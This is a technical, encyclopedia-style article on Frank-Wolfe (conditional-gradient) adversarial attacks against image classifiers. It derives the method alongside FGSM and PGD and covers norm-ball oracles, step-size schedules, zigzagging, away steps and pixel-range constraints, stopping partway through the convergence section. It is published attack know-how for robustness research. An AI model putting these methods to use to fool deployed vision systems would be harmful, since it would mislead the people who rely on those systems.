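# Frank-Wolfe (conditional-gradient) adversarial attacks on image classifiers

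## The attack problem and the Frank-Wolfe step

A Frank-Wolfe attack makes adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly and deliberately so that an image classifier gets them wrong, though a person would still label them easily. Its central step comes from an optimization algorithm that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956. The usual way to make adversarial examples is projected gradient descent (PGD), and most of the interest in the Frank-Wolfe attack is in whether it finds errors that PGD misses, or finds the same ones sooner. Both methods work on the same constrained minimization problem.

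### Adversarial examples as a minimization problem

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples". It showed that a well-chosen, imperceptible change to a test image could alter a network's prediction more or less arbitrarily, and that the altered image often fooled other networks too, including ones with a different architecture or different training data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a widely reprinted example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and the network GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon.

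To state the problem exactly, write the original image as a vector $x_{\text{ori}}$ of $d$ numbers, one per pixel and colour channel. For a 299 × 299 colour image $d$ is 268,203. The perturbation is the difference $\delta = x - x_{\text{ori}}$ between the attacked image and the original, and a norm measures its size. Three norms matter here. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, the $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes. All three belong to the family

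$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^d |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

with $\ell_\infty$ as the limit for large $p$. The attacker picks a norm and a radius $\varepsilon$, and may use any image in the threat set $\mathcal{X} = \{x : \|x - x_{\text{ori}}\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, pose the attack as

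$$\min_{x} f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_{\text{ori}}\|_p \le \varepsilon,$$

where $f$ is the attack loss, a function that is low when the classifier errs in the way the attacker wants.

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the classifier to predict a particular wrong label $y_{\text{tar}}$, and $f(x)$ is the classification loss $\ell(x, y_{\text{tar}})$, usually cross-entropy. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do, and $f(x) = -\ell(x, y_{\text{true}})$. Many papers equivalently write the untargeted problem as maximizing $\ell(x, y_{\text{true}})$. Targeted attacks are harder, since every targeted success is also an untargeted success but not vice versa. In both cases, $f$ is a proxy for the attacker's goal of changing the predicted label, which can happen well before $f$ reaches its minimum over the threat set.

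Pixel values must also stay in their legal range, such as $[0,1]$, a constraint that papers often leave in a footnote. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, includes it explicitly in the problem. Chen and colleagues instead clip the image to the legal range after each iteration. This is harmless because the original image is already in that range, so clipping can only move a coordinate closer to its original value or leave it unchanged.

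The attacker's access to the model matters as much as the choice of norm. A white-box attacker has the whole network and can compute the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ by backpropagation. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the same division in its taxonomy of attacks. In Chen and colleagues' black-box setting, the outputs are the scores for each class, and the attacker can estimate a gradient from them by evaluating the model many times. The basic algorithms all assume a gradient is available.

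### One signed step, or many with a projection

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest white-box attack. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the loss by its linear approximation around the original image,

$$f(x_{\text{ori}} + \delta) \approx f(x_{\text{ori}}) + \langle \nabla f(x_{\text{ori}}), \delta \rangle,$$

and looked for the best $\delta$ with no coordinate larger than $\varepsilon$. The inner product is a sum with one term per coordinate, so each coordinate can do its best independently of the others: it moves the full distance $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its own partial derivative. The attacked image is

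$$x = x_{\text{ori}} - \varepsilon \,\text{sign}(\nabla f(x_{\text{ori}})).$$

For an untargeted attack this is the more familiar formula with a plus sign and the gradient of the classifier's own loss.

The same calculation explains why tiny changes to each input can greatly change a model's output. If a linear model has $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$, the signed perturbation shifts its output by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs while the largest change to any input stays at $\varepsilon$. The method is exact for logistic regression. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack raised the error rate to 99%.

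A deep network is not linear, and over a full step of size $\varepsilon$ the approximation may be poor. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) makes the point that FGSM's design goal was speed, with no claim to find the best perturbation. The obvious repair is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. A few such steps can carry the image out of the threat set, so something has to bring it back, and that something is the projection. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the resulting attack the standard one. As a minimization it reads

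$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{X}}\big(x_t - \alpha \,\text{sign}(\nabla f(x_t))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the length of the step in each coordinate and $\Pi_{\mathcal{X}}$ returns the nearest point of the threat set. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball the projection just clips every coordinate of the perturbation to the interval from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. FGSM is the one-step relative: start at the original image, set $\alpha = \varepsilon$, stop after one iteration.

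The name "projected gradient descent" is slightly inaccurate for the $\ell_\infty$ attack, because in the optimization literature that method steps along the gradient itself, while the attack uses only the gradient's signs. Chen and colleagues note that this makes the attack steepest descent with respect to the $\ell_\infty$ norm: among all steps whose largest coordinate is $\alpha$, the signed step lowers the linear approximation most. They also give a practical reason for preferring the signed step, which is that the gradient is small near a correctly classified image, so a plain gradient step needs a huge multiplier to make progress. With such a multiplier, the iterate soon leaves the threat set, and projection then keeps it nearly in place.

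Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), restarting it from up to 100,000 random points around the same image. The runs ended far apart but with very similar losses. This held both for standard models, trained only on clean images, and for robust models, trained on attacked images to resist them. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they allowed that isolated better solutions might exist where gradient methods rarely land. The Frank-Wolfe attack uses only gradients, so if the conjecture is right, it should find few errors that a well-run PGD attack with restarts would miss. It may still be faster than PGD or give neater perturbations. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

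### The method of Frank and Wolfe

Marguerite Frank came to Princeton in 1955 and became a visitor in its Logistics Project, a centre of the new field of linear programming, which minimizes linear functions under linear inequalities. She was assigned to work with Wolfe, a postdoctoral instructor, on doing the same for quadratic functions. They replaced one hard problem with a sequence of linear ones, which people already knew how to solve. Frank recalls in *Greedy Algorithms, Frank-Wolfe and Friends*, from the history-of-mathematics archive MacTutor, that she showed Wolfe some jottings, and he reproached her for not having established convergence and then immediately established it himself. She adds that her memory may be at fault.

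Levitin and Polyak generalized the algorithm in 1966 and called it the conditional gradient method, a name still in use. It was then relatively obscure for decades, mainly because it converges slowly. Pokutta (2023), in *The Frank-Wolfe algorithm*, dates the revival to around 2013, when machine learning had produced large problems with awkward constraints for which low-compute iterations mattered more than a good convergence rate. Jaggi (2013), in *Revisiting Frank-Wolfe*, gave stronger convergence results for convex problems, showed that they still hold when the linear subproblems are solved only approximately, and unified a number of existing sparse greedy methods under the algorithm. Bomze, Rinaldi and Zeffiro (2021), in *Frank-Wolfe and friends*, include adversarial attacks in their survey of its standard applications, alongside traffic assignment and matrix completion.

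Each iteration has two moves. From the current image $x_t$ the attacker computes the gradient and passes it to a linear minimization oracle (LMO), a routine that returns the point of the threat set where a given linear function is smallest:

$$v_t \in \operatorname*{argmin}_{v \in \mathcal{X}} \langle \nabla f(x_t), v \rangle.$$

This $v_t$ also minimizes the whole linear approximation $f(x_t) + \langle \nabla f(x_t), v - x_t \rangle$, since the terms without $v$ are constants. The attacker then averages $v_t$ with the current image:

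$$x_{t+1} = (1 - \gamma_t)\, x_t + \gamma_t\, v_t, \qquad 0 \le \gamma_t \le 1.$$

The step averages $x_t$ with $v_t$ because the linear approximation is only good near $x_t$, whereas its minimizer $v_t$ is on the boundary of the threat set and may be far away. The attacker therefore moves only a fraction $\gamma_t$ of the way toward $v_t$. Attacks differ in how they set $\gamma_t$, and some also average past gradients. The current image $x_t$ was itself a candidate for the LMO, so $\langle \nabla f(x_t), v_t - x_t \rangle$ cannot be positive and, to first order, the step does not increase $f$.

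No projection appears anywhere, and none is needed. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, and $x_{t+1}$ lies on the segment from $x_t$ to $v_t$. The LMO returns only points of the threat set, so if $x_t$ is in the set then $x_{t+1}$ is too, and the original image, where the attack starts, certainly is. For a norm ball the triangle inequality gives the same result in one line:

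$$\|x_{t+1} - x_{\text{ori}}\|_p \le (1-\gamma_t)\|x_t - x_{\text{ori}}\|_p + \gamma_t \|v_t - x_{\text{ori}}\|_p \le (1-\gamma_t)\varepsilon + \gamma_t\varepsilon = \varepsilon.$$

The argument requires a convex constraint set. $\ell_p$ balls are convex for every $p \ge 1$, but the set of images that differ from the original in at most a fixed number of pixels is not. For example, two images that each alter a different single pixel both satisfy a one-pixel limit, but their average alters two pixels.

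### The oracle on norm balls

An LMO can be an expensive routine in general, but for $\ell_p$ balls it has a closed form, which Chen and colleagues derive from Hölder's inequality. Write $g$ for the gradient and $v = x_{\text{ori}} + \varepsilon h$ with $\|h\|_p \le 1$. Then

$$\langle g, v \rangle = \langle g, x_{\text{ori}} \rangle + \varepsilon \langle g, h \rangle,$$

and only the last term depends on the choice of $h$. Hölder's inequality bounds it. If $1/p + 1/q = 1$, then $|\langle g, h\rangle| \le \|g\|_q \|h\|_p$, so $\langle g, h \rangle$ can never fall below $-\|g\|_q$. For $1 < p < \infty$ and a nonzero gradient, the vector

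$$h_i = -\,\text{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{|g_i|^{q-1}}{\|g\|_q^{\,q-1}}$$

attains the bound. To check, multiply by $g_i$ and sum: the result is $-\|g\|_q^q / \|g\|_q^{q-1} = -\|g\|_q$. And because $(q-1)p = q$, the $p$-th powers of the $|h_i|$ add up to exactly 1, so $h$ is allowed.

The exponent $q-1$ controls how strongly the LMO's output depends on the sizes of the partial derivatives. For $p = 2$ it equals 1, and the LMO returns the negative gradient rescaled to length $\varepsilon$. As $p$ grows towards infinity, the exponent falls to 0 and $|g_i|^{q-1}$ tends to 1 for every nonzero $g_i$, so only the signs of the entries matter. As $p$ falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit, and the output concentrates on the gradient entry that is largest in absolute value. If two entries tie for largest at $p = 1$, the LMO may choose either.

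For a three-pixel image with gradient $g = (3, -1, 0.5)$, the norms are $\|g\|_1 = 4.5$, $\|g\|_2 \approx 3.20$ and $\|g\|_\infty = 3$.

| Threat set | LMO output minus $x_{\text{ori}}$ | For $g = (3, -1, 0.5)$ | Change in the linear function, relative to $x_{\text{ori}}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\ell_\infty$ ball | $-\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g)$ | $\varepsilon\,(-1,\ 1,\ -1)$ | $-4.5\,\varepsilon$ |
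| $\ell_2$ ball | $-\varepsilon\, g / \lVert g\rVert_2$ | $\varepsilon\,(-0.94,\ 0.31,\ -0.16)$ | $-3.20\,\varepsilon$ |
| $\ell_1$ ball | $-\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g_k)\, e_k$, with $k$ the position of the largest $\lvert g_i\rvert$ | $\varepsilon\,(-1,\ 0,\ 0)$ | $-3\,\varepsilon$ |

Here $e_k$ is the vector with a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere. For equal $\varepsilon$, the $\ell_\infty$ ball offers the most room because it contains the $\ell_2$ ball, which contains the $\ell_1$ ball, so the last column is not a ranking of the norms. The shape of the ball affects how far each pixel moves. On the $\ell_\infty$ ball the third pixel moves as far as the first although its derivative is six times smaller, and on the $\ell_1$ ball it does not move at all.

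The LMO in the $\ell_\infty$ row, evaluated at the original image, returns exactly the FGSM image, so a Frank-Wolfe attack with $\gamma_0 = 1$ would reach that image in its first step. Frank-Wolfe is almost as closely related to PGD. Khademi and Silveti-Falls (2025), in *Adaptive Conditional Gradient Descent*, treat Frank-Wolfe and normalized steepest descent as two versions of one template, in which both compute the same LMO output over a norm ball. Steepest descent adds a multiple of that output to the current point, while Frank-Wolfe moves the current point towards it. The signed step in PGD is a steepest descent step of this kind, followed by a projection.

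Two iterations on the three-pixel image are enough to separate the methods. Use the $\ell_\infty$ ball with $\gamma = 0.6$ for Frank-Wolfe and $\alpha = 0.6\,\varepsilon$ for PGD. Starting from the original image, both arrive at the perturbation $\varepsilon(-0.6, 0.6, -0.6)$. Suppose the gradient there is $(2, 1, 0.5)$, so that the second derivative has changed sign. PGD steps to $\varepsilon(-1.2, 0, -1.2)$, which lies outside the threat set, and the projection clips this to $\varepsilon(-1, 0, -1)$. For Frank-Wolfe the LMO returns the corner $\varepsilon(-1, -1, -1)$, and the average is

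$$0.4 \cdot \varepsilon(-0.6,\ 0.6,\ -0.6) + 0.6 \cdot \varepsilon(-1,\ -1,\ -1) = \varepsilon(-0.84,\ -0.36,\ -0.84).$$

PGD has two coordinates on the boundary, and Frank-Wolfe has none.

People use the method for two reasons. First, linear minimization takes little computation even over some sets where projection is itself a computationally demanding optimization problem. Second, after $t$ steps a Frank-Wolfe point is a weighted average of the starting point and at most $t$ outputs of the LMO. On an $\ell_1$ ball, each output alters a single coordinate, so the attack changes at most $t$ coordinates.

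Neither reason applies much to the $\ell_\infty$ ball, the usual choice in attacks. Combettes and Pokutta (2021), in *Complexity of Linear Minimization and Projection on Some Sets*, point out that projection and linear minimization both have simple closed forms there. The LMO returns a corner of the ball, so its output typically alters every pixel. Any advantage over PGD on this ball must come from the path the averaging takes through the threat set.

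## The white-box attack, step by step

Chen and colleagues presented their attack at the AAAI conference in 2020. Its white-box version is the Frank-Wolfe iteration with one addition: a running average of past gradients, usually known as momentum. The attack starts from the original image, $x_0 = x_{\text{ori}}$, and repeats three operations:

$$\begin{aligned}
m_t &= \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\nabla f(x_t),\\
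v_t &\in \operatorname*{argmin}_{v \in \mathcal{X}} \langle m_t, v\rangle,\\
x_{t+1} &= x_t + \gamma_t\,(v_t - x_t).
\end{aligned}$$

The attacker mixes the new gradient into the average $m_t$, passes that average to the LMO, and moves the current image a fraction $\gamma_t$ of the way to the point the LMO returns. After $T$ rounds, the attack outputs $x_T$. Each round needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, as a PGD step does, and the remaining arithmetic on the image takes little compute.

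The number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly earlier gradients lose weight in the average. Because the average starts at $m_{-1} = \nabla f(x_0)$, the first LMO call uses the gradient at the original image. In call $t+1$, that gradient has weight $\beta^t$. Chen and colleagues tried $\beta$ = 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 and chose 0.9 for white-box attacks on both MNIST and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At 0.9, the first gradient makes up 66% of the average in the fifth call. In a short attack, the LMO therefore tends to repeat its first output for most pixels, unless later gradients are much larger than the first. They may well be, since the gradient is small near a correctly classified image.

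### The $\ell_\infty$ update and its pull-back term

On the $\ell_\infty$ ball the LMO's answer is $v_t = x_{\text{ori}} - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(m_t)$. Putting this into the last line of the loop gives

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma_t\,\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(m_t) - \gamma_t\,(x_t - x_{\text{ori}}).$$

The middle term is a signed gradient step of length $\gamma_t\varepsilon$, like PGD's. The last term, which PGD lacks, pulls each pixel back towards its original value in proportion to how far it has moved. This pull is as large as the gradient step exactly when the pixel has moved by $\varepsilon$, so the pixel cannot move any further than that.

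Chen and colleagues call the pull-back the algorithm's key advantage because it encourages small perturbations. It slows a pixel's approach to the boundary but does not make the pixel settle inside the ball. If the sign of $m_t$ at a pixel never changes, the pixel's remaining distance to the boundary is multiplied by $1-\gamma$ at each step. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the pixel has covered 41% of the distance after five steps, 65% after ten and 88% after twenty. The attack brings such a pixel as close to the boundary as PGD does if it runs for enough steps.

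In the first step the pull-back is zero, because $x_0 = x_{\text{ori}}$, and what remains is FGSM with radius $\gamma_0\varepsilon$.

### The perturbation as a weighted average

The loop has a closed form that makes its behaviour easier to see. Write $s_l = v_l - x_{\text{ori}}$ for the LMO's answer in iteration $l$, measured from the original image. In terms of the perturbation, each step is $\delta_{l+1} = (1-\gamma_l)\,\delta_l + \gamma_l s_l$, so every step multiplies the weight of all earlier answers by $1-\gamma_l$ and adds a new answer with weight $\gamma_l$. After $K$ steps,

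$$\delta_K = \delta_0\prod_{l=0}^{K-1}(1-\gamma_l) + \sum_{l=0}^{K-1}\alpha_l\, s_l, \qquad \alpha_l = \gamma_l\prod_{i=l+1}^{K-1}(1-\gamma_i).$$

*Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, 2020) proves this for step sizes of the form $\gamma_k = c/(c+k)$ with $c > 1$. The weights $\alpha_l$ never decrease with $l$, so later answers count at least as much as earlier ones. The weights sum to one because $\gamma_0 = 1$, which leaves the starting point with zero weight after the first step.

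For the common choice $c = 2$, that is $\gamma_k = 2/(k+2)$, most of the product cancels:

$$\alpha_l = \frac{2}{l+2}\cdot\frac{l+1}{l+3}\cdot\frac{l+2}{l+4}\cdots\frac{K-1}{K+1} = \frac{2(l+1)}{K(K+1)}.$$

The weights grow in equal increments, so after four steps they are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The borderline case $c = 1$ gives the plain average, with weight $1/K$ for each answer.

With a constant step size $\gamma$, the weights become $\alpha_l = \gamma(1-\gamma)^{K-1-l}$. They add up to $1 - (1-\gamma)^K$, and the remaining weight, $(1-\gamma)^K$, stays on the original image. Chen and colleagues used constant steps in their white-box experiments, searching from 0.1 to 0.9 and choosing 0.5 for MNIST and 0.1 for ImageNet.

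| Step size | Original image | Call 1 | Call 2 | Call 3 | Call 4 | Call 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2/(k+2)$ | 0 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| constant 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| constant 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

At $\gamma = 0.1$, the original image still has 59% of the weight in the iterate after five steps. More generally, the triangle inequality gives $\|\delta_K\|_p \le (1-(1-\gamma)^K)\,\varepsilon$ for every norm ball, regardless of the network or its gradients. An attack that uses a small constant step and stops early therefore always produces a small perturbation.

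On the $\ell_\infty$ ball, each $s_l$ has entries $\pm\varepsilon$ (except at pixels with a zero gradient), so a pixel's final displacement is a weighted average of its signs, scaled by $\varepsilon$. With $\gamma_k = 2/(k+2)$, a pixel ends exactly on the boundary if its sign was the same in every call, and inside it if the sign changed. PGD's final displacement doesn't record the path in this way, because clipping discards any part of a step that leaves the ball.

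### Choosing the step size

Both of these schedules fix $\gamma_t$ without using the loss. *Conditional Gradient Methods* (Braun, Carderera and colleagues, 2022), a survey of this family of algorithms, describes alternatives. Line search tries points along the segment from $x_t$ to $v_t$ and takes the one with the lowest loss, so the loss never rises. In an attack, each trial point requires another forward pass through the network. The short-step rule avoids this search by setting $\gamma_t = \min\{G_t / (L\|v_t - x_t\|^2),\, 1\}$, where $G_t$ is the decrease that the linear approximation predicts for a full move to $v_t$, and $L$ bounds how fast the gradient can change. If the bound is correct, this rule also guarantees that the loss does not rise. But nobody knows a tight $L$ for a large network, and a loose one makes the steps needlessly short. Braun and colleagues also describe adaptive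 rules that estimate $L$ during the run. They report, as a rule of thumb, that step-size rules converge better in practice the less they depend on global or arbitrary constants.

Most attacks use a fixed step-size schedule. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts recommend $c/(c+k)$ as effective in practice, since optimizing the step size at each iteration takes extra computation. *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) gives $2/(k+2)$ as the standard choice and names an adaptive rule that takes little computation as a possible improvement. With a fixed schedule, the loss can go up from one iteration to the next.

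### Zigzagging on a two-pixel problem

A two-variable problem is enough to show this. Take the attack loss

$$f(\delta) = -\delta_1 + 2\,(\delta_2 - 0.25)^2$$

on the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 1, which is a square with corners $(\pm1, \pm1)$. The gradient is $(-1,\ 4(\delta_2 - 0.25))$. The attacker should push $\delta_1$ all the way to 1 and set $\delta_2$ to 0.25, for a loss of $-1$. That solution lies in the middle of an edge of the square, and the LMO can only return corners.

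Start from zero with $\gamma_k = 2/(k+2)$ and no momentum. The gradient at the start is $(-1,-1)$, so the LMO returns $(1,1)$, and since $\gamma_0 = 1$ the attack jumps there. This is the FGSM point, and its loss is 0.125, exactly what the original image had. From then on the LMO always gives $+1$ for $\delta_1$, which stays at 1. For $\delta_2$ it returns $-1$ whenever $\delta_2$ is above 0.25 and $+1$ whenever it is below:

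$$\tfrac13\cdot 1 - \tfrac23 = -\tfrac13, \qquad \tfrac12\cdot\left(-\tfrac13\right) + \tfrac12 = \tfrac13, \qquad \tfrac35\cdot\tfrac13 - \tfrac25 = -\tfrac15.$$

The table sets this beside PGD with signed steps of length 0.5.

| Steps taken | Frank-Wolfe $\delta$ | Loss | Signed PGD $\delta$ | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.125 | (0, 0) | 0.125 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 0.125 | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.375 |
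| 2 | (1, −1/3) | −0.319 | (1, 0) | −0.875 |
| 3 | (1, 1/3) | −0.986 | (1, 0.5) | −0.875 |
| 4 | (1, −1/5) | −0.595 | (1, 0) | −0.875 |
| 5 | (1, 1/5) | −0.995 | (1, 0.5) | −0.875 |

PGD is ahead after two steps but then makes no further progress, because $\delta_2$ keeps alternating between 0 and 0.5, always 0.25 from the best value. Frank-Wolfe also jumps back and forth, but its jumps shrink as $\gamma_k$ shrinks. With a constant $\gamma = 0.5$ it would do worse than PGD here, since $\delta_2$ would end up alternating between values close to $1/3$ and $-1/3$. Frank-Wolfe's advantage in this example therefore comes from the decreasing schedule, and a PGD attacker can also shorten the steps over time.

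Part of the problem comes from using only the signs of the gradient. Projected gradient descent with the full gradient and a step size of 0.25 moves $\delta_2$ to 0.25 in its first step and reaches the exact solution in four steps, because the gradient shrinks as $\delta_2$ nears its best value. The LMO on the $\ell_\infty$ ball and signed PGD both discard this change in size.

The loss in the Frank-Wolfe column rises between steps 3 and 4. The algorithm as written returns the last image, which therefore may not be the best one. An attacker can avoid this problem by stopping at the first misclassification or by keeping the image with the lowest loss so far. Either option adds almost no computation, because the forward pass already computes the loss.

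*On the Global Linear Convergence of Frank-Wolfe Optimization Variants* (Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi, 2015) describes the general pattern, known as zigzagging. When the solution lies on a face of the threat set, the iterates move toward one corner of that face and then another, and convergence is slow. In the example, the exact solution is $\tfrac58(1,1) + \tfrac38(1,-1)$, and the attack has to build up those two weights by stepping toward each corner in turn.

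Line search does not cure this. Braun and colleagues work through a one-variable problem, minimizing $x^2$ on $[-1,1]$ starting from 1, where line search finds the solution at once while $2/(t+2)$ produces $-1, \tfrac13, -\tfrac13, \tfrac15$ and so on. On the two-variable problem the order is reversed. Line search from zero gives, to two decimals,

$$(0.50,\ 0.50),\quad (0.61,\ 0.17),\quad (0.70,\ 0.37),\quad (0.74,\ 0.20).$$

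The loss falls at every step, but after four steps it has only reached $-0.74$. A full step to a corner would also move $\delta_2$ far past its best value, so line search shortens each step and $\delta_1$ approaches 1 slowly.

### Momentum, away steps and pairwise steps

Momentum is the simplest of the proposed fixes. If the gradient at a pixel changes sign in every iteration, its average changes sign less often, so the LMO's output is steadier. Chen and colleagues report that this speeds up convergence in practice, and Korotkova and Katrutsa also describe it as a way to reduce zigzagging. In the example, however, with $\beta = 0.9$ and the schedule $2/(k+2)$, $\delta_2$ jumps to 1 and stays there for three steps, because the first gradient outweighs the newer ones that point the other way. It then drops to 0.2, because momentum affects the timing of the LMO's switches but the LMO still returns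 only corners.

In 1970, Philip Wolfe proposed a more direct fix called the away step. The current point is a weighted average of earlier LMO outputs, some of which turn out to be bad. The ordinary step reduces all the old weights by the same factor, so a bad output loses influence only gradually. An away step removes weight from one bad output specifically.

To do this the attacker has to remember the average's ingredients. The active set $\mathcal{S}_t$ contains every answer, or atom, whose weight $\alpha_v$ is still above zero. The starting point can be an atom too. In each iteration of the version that Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi analyse, the attacker finds two atoms: the LMO's answer $s_t$, which is the best in the whole threat set according to the gradient, and the worst atom already in use,

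$$a_t \in \operatorname*{argmax}_{v \in \mathcal{S}_t}\langle\nabla f(x_t), v\rangle.$$

Moving towards $s_t$ promises a decrease of $\langle\nabla f(x_t), x_t - s_t\rangle$ per unit of step size, and moving away from $a_t$ promises $\langle\nabla f(x_t), a_t - x_t\rangle$. The attacker takes whichever promises more, with ties going to the ordinary step. An away step sets

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \gamma\,(x_t - a_t), \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le \frac{\alpha_{a_t}}{1 - \alpha_{a_t}}.$$

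The away step multiplies all weights by $1+\gamma$ and then subtracts $\gamma$ from the weight of $a_t$, so the weights still sum to one. At the largest allowed $\gamma$, the weight of $a_t$ reaches zero and the atom drops out of the active set.

On the two-variable problem, with line search and the original image as the first atom, the away-step method takes the same first four steps as before. At $(0.74, 0.20)$ the original image still has weight 0.26, which is the only reason $\delta_1$ is below 1. By the linear estimate, an away step now improves the objective more than an ordinary one. The attack therefore drops the original image from the average and moves to $(1, 0.26)$, on the edge of the square. One ordinary step along the edge then reaches the solution exactly.

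A pairwise step combines the two directions by moving along $s_t - a_t$, which transfers weight from the worst atom to the best one and leaves the other weights unchanged. An away step spreads the freed weight over all remaining atoms, some of which may need correcting later. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi can prove less about how fast pairwise steps converge, but find that they often do better than away steps in practice, especially when the solution needs only a few atoms. Their convergence-rate theorems cover convex functions that are strongly convex or meet a somewhat weaker condition, but a deep network's attack loss is generally not convex.

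A fully corrective variant re-optimizes all the weights before each new LMO call. This makes sense when the LMO is the slow part. In an image attack, the LMO takes negligible time but computing gradients is slow, and re-optimizing the weights requires more gradients.

### Why the active set is awkward in batches

The plain attack needs to store only the current image and the momentum vector. An active set grows by at most one atom per iteration, and on the $\ell_\infty$ ball each atom is a full-size image. Twenty atoms for a 299 × 299 colour image take about 21 megabytes as 32-bit numbers, or roughly 2 gigabytes for a batch of 100 images. Storing only the signs takes much less memory. Finding the worst atom takes time proportional to the number of atoms times the number of pixels.

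For attacks of ten or twenty iterations, the irregular control flow is probably a bigger problem than the memory use. A graphics processor is fast when it applies the same operations to many images at once, as the plain attack does. With away steps, one image in the batch may need an ordinary step while another needs an away step. The images also differ in the size of their active sets, their largest allowed steps, and when atoms drop out. Korotkova and Katrutsa found the away-step attack so poorly suited to batches that they timed it one image at a time, so its running times are not comparable with those of the batched methods. Padding every active set to the same size and masking the empty slots would get around this but waste some computation.

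Some variants need no active set. Braun and colleagues describe one for polytopes with a suitable structure, and it ran faster than the active-set methods in a comparison on a video-analysis problem with 660 variables. The $\ell_\infty$ ball looks like a good candidate, since the attacker can read a corner to move away from directly off the current image. To find this corner, the attacker moves each pixel that is strictly inside its allowed interval to the endpoint that is worse for the attack according to the gradient, and leaves the other pixels where they are. However, every pixel must stay in its interval, so one pixel that has almost reached its better endpoint limits the step for the entire image. An active set can also limit the step, though for a different reason. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi point out that the same point in a cube has many decompositions into corners, so the largest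 step an active set allows can be shorter than the cube would permit.

### Keeping pixel values legal

So far the threat set has been the whole norm ball, without the legal pixel range. Chen and colleagues clip the image after each iteration, moving every pixel to the nearest legal value. This is a projection onto the box $[0,1]^d$, so the attack as people run it on images is not strictly projection-free. Clipping also changes the image between steps, so the weighted-average formula no longer holds.

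For the $\ell_\infty$ ball both problems have an easy solution. The ball restricts each pixel to an interval, and so does the pixel range. Their intersection is again a box, in which pixel $i$ lies between

$$l_i = \max(0,\ x_{\text{ori},i} - \varepsilon) \qquad\text{and}\qquad u_i = \min(1,\ x_{\text{ori},i} + \varepsilon).$$

As on the ball itself, the LMO sets each pixel separately, to $l_i$ if $m_{t,i}$ is positive, $u_i$ if it is negative, and any value in the interval if it is zero. This takes no more work than computing the signs. Every iterate is then valid without clipping, and the image after $K$ steps is again an exact weighted average of LMO outputs, with these endpoints replacing $x_{\text{ori},i} \pm \varepsilon$.

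The two treatments give the same image for a single full step, because clipping $x_{\text{ori},i} \pm \varepsilon$ to $[0,1]$ yields $l_i$ or $u_i$, but they differ with partial steps. Suppose a dark pixel has the value 0.02, $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, $\gamma$ is 0.1, and the attack darkens the pixel at every step. The ordinary LMO returns the invalid value $-0.03$, so the pixel crosses zero on the fifth step and is clipped to exactly 0. The box LMO returns 0, and after five steps the pixel is still at about 0.012. Pixels therefore reach the ends of the range in fewer steps with clipping than with the box LMO. The difference should matter most on MNIST, where most of each image is pure black background that can only get brighter.

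The choice also affects the Frank-Wolfe gap, which is the largest possible decrease in the linear approximation within the threat set. If the attacker computes the gap over the ball alone, it includes moves to illegal pixel values. A black pixel adds to the gap if darkening it would lower the linear approximation, even though it can't get any darker. The gap can therefore stay well above zero at an image that no legal change would improve to first order. The box LMO gives the gap for the attacker's actual problem, in which pixel values must stay legal.

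This gives Frank-Wolfe no advantage over PGD on the $\ell_\infty$ ball, because projecting onto the same box also just means clipping each pixel to $[l_i, u_i]$. For $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ balls, an LMO for the ball and the pixel range together cannot treat each pixel separately, because all the pixels share one budget and how far one can move depends on how far the others have moved.

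## What the convergence theorem guarantees

Chen and colleagues prove that their white-box attack converges as the number of steps $T$ grows. They measure convergence by the Frank-Wolfe gap, so the theorem is about how close the attack comes to a stationary point of the attack loss and does not guarantee that the predicted label changes.

### The Frank-Wolfe gap

At an image $x$ in the threat set, the gap is

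$$g(x) = \max_{v \in \mathcal{X}} \langle \nabla f(x),\, x - v\rangle,$$

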